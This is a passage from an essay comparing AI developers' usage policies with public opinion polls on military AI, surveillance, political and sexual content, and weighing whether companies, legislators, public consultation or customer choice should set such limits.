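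Chinese developers have less choice. Rules that China adopted in July 2023 require providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use, for example by warning users or suspending the service. Official guidance from February 2024 added 31 safety risks, such as content that subverts state power. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek drew directly on this guidance when they forbade content "overthrowing the socialist system" or undermining the state's religious policy. Their policies were among the most similar in his survey.

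American companies' rules on gambling and campaign leaflets reflect their own judgement. The Chinese clauses show what the Chinese state values, but very little about what people at DeepSeek think.

These duties apply to companies that run a service, not to models that people download. Alibaba attached no list of forbidden uses to Qwen-VL, a downloadable model in Klyman's survey. Its licence protected Alibaba's business by restricting companies with more than 100 million users and forbidding training other models on the output, but left other uses up to the user. Outside China, Mistral and xAI also released models, Mixtral and Grok-1, under a standard software licence with no limits on use. A downloaded Chinese model may still reflect the state's preferences, because the government also presses developers to censor what their models produce.

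Bans on illegal content, harassment and disinformation recur in most countries. Rules on lawful work follow national lines less neatly. Of the nine developers that restricted political content in 2024, seven were American, one was Canadian and one British. The five that Klyman names as restricting surveillance were all American. DeepSeek banned some kinds of sexual content broadly, but so did the American start-ups Adept and Together. Only the clauses on socialism, religious policy and the honour of the state clearly belong to one country. (The survey included so few developers from anywhere but America that a single company can look like a national tradition.)

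### Military work and surveillance in the polls

American pollsters asked about military AI repeatedly in early 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Quinnipiac University interviewed a random sample by telephone for *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Morning Consult conducted the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) for ITIF, a technology think tank. YouGov (2026) polled for The Economist, and Change Research surveyed registered voters for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

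| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March, 1,397 adults | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | Support 36%, oppose 51% |
| Same poll | The same about AI "in surveillance for security purposes" | Support 45%, oppose 44% |
| ARI, 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | Should AI weapons ever decide on their own to take a human life in war? | Agree 29%, disagree 57% |
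| Same poll | May the government use AI to track citizens' communications and movements continuously? | Yes 24%, no 62% |
| ITIF, 25 February, 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
| YouGov, 6–9 March, American adults | May AI companies restrict military use, or may the military use the tools as it wants? | Companies 44%, military 25% |
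| Change Research, 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company objects to certain military uses? | Company decides 42%, compromise 23%, military may use it anyway 17% |

Anthropic's two limits are close to what most Americans say they want. In ITIF's poll, 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. OpenAI's principles of July 2026 are more permissive than Anthropic's limits, since they could allow a drone to attack without a human approving each strike. Google's principles, which only weigh benefits against risks, could also allow lethal force without a human making the final decision.

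Anthropic's rules for ordinary police work, on the other hand, may be stricter than many people would choose. In the same poll, 46 per cent said the government should be able to use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a warrant. Anthropic's general policy forbids it even under those conditions.

The polls are much less clear about who should decide. Support for the company fell from 53 per cent in the ITIF poll to 42 per cent in the Change Research poll, probably in part because Change Research offered a compromise. ARI asked what the government should do if a company refused to allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In response, 41 per cent chose to negotiate, while 28 per cent wanted to compel the company or ban it from doing business in the country. ARI didn't offer the obvious alternative of buying from another company. Opinion also splits by party, so a company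 that promised to follow "the public" would have to say which part of it. In YouGov's poll, Democrats favoured letting companies set limits by 64 per cent to 10, while Republicans favoured the military's freedom by 47 to 24.

These opinions are also unsettled. More than half of those ITIF polled had heard little or nothing about the dispute. In a Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025, support for building AI weapons rose to 53 per cent when respondents were told to assume that another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). A developer could cite poll results for or against weapons work, depending on whether the question mentioned another country's weapons.

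*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) provides the best international evidence. For the study, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries: China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Participants rated six military uses on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The mildest use was finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, and the most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The defence system received the lowest average rating in every country, but that average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Participants would probably have rated an attacking weapon lower still.

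People in all nine countries tended to accept AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes, but most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll opposed AI that selects targets. The wording may explain much of the difference, because an AI that identifies targets leaves the choice to somebody else.

Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI. The best predictor of support was whether a person thought AI was good for society, followed by how willing the person was to use military force. Principled opposition to letting machines make life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system, but had almost no relation to support for the six uses taken together. National values therefore seem to explain less than a comparison of DeepSeek's terms with Anthropic's would suggest, although some Chinese participants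 may have hesitated to criticise their army.

### Political and sexual content in the polls

YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* found that 73 per cent thought AI tools should not be allowed to recommend how people vote, and 11 per cent thought they should. This concerns a chatbot's advice to voters, not a candidate's request for help with a leaflet. Quinnipiac's question was closer to campaigning. It asked how the federal government should handle AI-generated images or audio in political advertisements, and 45 per cent chose disclosure, 38 per cent a complete ban and 11 per cent no regulation. Nobody seems to have asked the public about AI help with an honest written leaflet, which OpenAI bans, but it would be surprising if most people wanted to ban that when fewer than half would ban AI-generated images or audio.

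The public and the developers agree most clearly about sexual images of real people. In YouGov's poll, 89 per cent opposed letting AI make explicit content of real adults without their consent. After the Grok scandal, YouGov found that 87 per cent of Britons thought companies should not be allowed to generate "undressed" pictures of adults. These results don't cover fiction about invented adults, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can cite them as support for its position on erotica.

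### Experiments in asking the public

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to let public opinion shape their models. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own constitution.

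The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than the model trained on the other list, and was about as capable. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

OpenAI funded outside experiments in 2023, and in August 2025 it published its own study, called collective alignment. Just over 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to difficult prompts and explained their preferences. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, found that people mostly agreed with it, and amended it in some of the places where they didn't.

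Both experiments dealt more with how a model should answer than with what customers may do with it. A principle such as "be impartial" doesn't help Anthropic decide whether a detective may use Claude to read a suspect's messages, and ranking chatbot answers doesn't settle whether OpenAI should supply an army. Participants helped shape the assistant's manners and some of its judgements, but the companies alone decided which customers to serve.

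### The company's conscience

The companies could go on deciding for themselves. One argument for this is that the developer takes part in the work and remains responsible for its part even if it is outvoted. If most Americans came to want autonomous weapons, Anthropic's engineers would still be the ones building them. In ITIF's poll, 67 per cent agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to limit how people use their products, even if the government wants something else.

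That is not the same as trusting the companies to choose the right limits. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69 per cent of Americans trusted AI developers little or not at all to do what is best for their users. When ITIF asked whom people trusted most with decisions about AI, 14 per cent chose the companies and 14 per cent chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board came first with only 22 per cent, so no institution has a public mandate to make these decisions.

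The main problem with relying on a developer's conscience is that the market is concentrated, so one company's scruple can have nearly the effect of a law. Klyman adds that smaller developers can hardly reach customers without the few large cloud companies. A company can also drop a scruple whenever it likes, as Google did with its pledge on weapons, and the people the scruple protected have no way to object.

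### Legislators

A law binds every supplier, so a scrupulous company doesn't lose its contract to a less scrupulous one. It can also protect people who never accepted any terms of service. Government rules have wide support. In a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Several of the voters who rejected all of Change Research's options on military access wrote that Congress should decide.

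In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen of Oxford University argues that contracts can't substitute for law. OpenAI negotiated its safeguards hastily and in private, without oversight by Congress. Even the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is an internal policy, not a statute. If Rosen is right, the dispute over Anthropic's limits arose largely because legislators had left the questions open.

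They may go on leaving them open. A Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 67 per cent doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively. Since 2024, when a Democrat was president, distrust had risen from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fallen from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans. People apparently trust regulation more when their own party is in charge of it.

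A state can also regulate too much, as the clauses in Baidu's terms show. The free-speech group FIRE (2026) found that 92 per cent of Americans thought it at least somewhat important for governments to protect free speech when they regulate AI. In a poll of 1,251 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026), 53 per cent said the government should not be able to force AI companies to give it unrestricted access for military operations, and 66 per cent said the same about analysing citizens' personal data.

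The most serious failure concerns people outside the United States. Rosen notes that neither company's terms with the Pentagon protected foreigners from mass surveillance, and Congress has little reason to protect them because they can't vote.

### Could the public decide directly?

Consultation could include those people and give them time and evidence before asking for their views, which elections and telephone polls don't do well. A developer could invite Kenyans as well as Americans to discuss foreign surveillance, and could also invite the sex worker whom the company's lawyer overlooked.

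So far, however, the developer has chosen the questions and decided which answers to adopt. A consultation the company may ignore is market research, even if the company conducts it sincerely. To give the public real power, OpenAI would have to promise in advance to follow the result, including on a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also have to tell participants what the contract said, which the Pentagon would probably not allow.

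Majorities can also be unfair. Klyman warns that marginalised groups have fewer resources to persuade companies that their content is acceptable, and that centralised decisions often reinforce the majority's views. A sex worker may be consulted about a rule and still be outvoted. Consultation is therefore more useful for learning how a rule would affect people than for deciding whether to impose it.

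### Choosing another supplier

Developers don't all have to set the same policy, because customers can choose between them. A novelist who wants explicit scenes can use Grok, and a company that wants none can buy Claude, without the two having to agree about erotica. Sam Altman appealed to a similar idea when he said that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", as Fortune (2025) reported.

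Some evidence suggests that customers notice a company's values. After the Pentagon dispute, Claude overtook ChatGPT in phone app downloads for the first time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026). In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words*, a 62-year-old woman from Ohio said that Anthropic's refusal had made her "more positive about them than any of the others". But the apps are free to download, and publicity may have driven the downloads as much as support for Anthropic's position did. Most people choose an assistant for what it can do. Few will compare usage policies first, and those who do can't see the exceptions that each company has negotiated.

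Choice between developers also fails when their policies are similar. Fortune reported that during the dispute Altman told his staff OpenAI would seek the same limits as Anthropic on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Surveillance and military work raise a deeper objection, because the customer is not the person most at risk. A protester whose messages the police want to read doesn't choose the model used to read them. If one developer refuses the job, the police's freedom to choose another supplier harms him.

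### Who bears the cost of a mistake?

No single answer suits all four kinds of work. Adult fiction harms few people except perhaps the reader, so customers can reasonably choose among suppliers with different rules, as long as the law protects children and real people's likenesses. Campaigning affects voters and rival candidates who may use a different assistant or none. Legislators are better placed than OpenAI to require disclosure from every campaign, though they have an interest in their own re-election and shouldn't judge which leaflets are true.

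Military work and surveillance need legal limits most, because the people who would suffer from a mistake can't protect themselves by switching suppliers. A developer may still refuse more than the law requires, and its refusal matters most where the law protects nobody, as is now the case for foreigners under mass surveillance. Until a legislature protects them, they depend on the moral judgement of a few companies, which could at least consult them.
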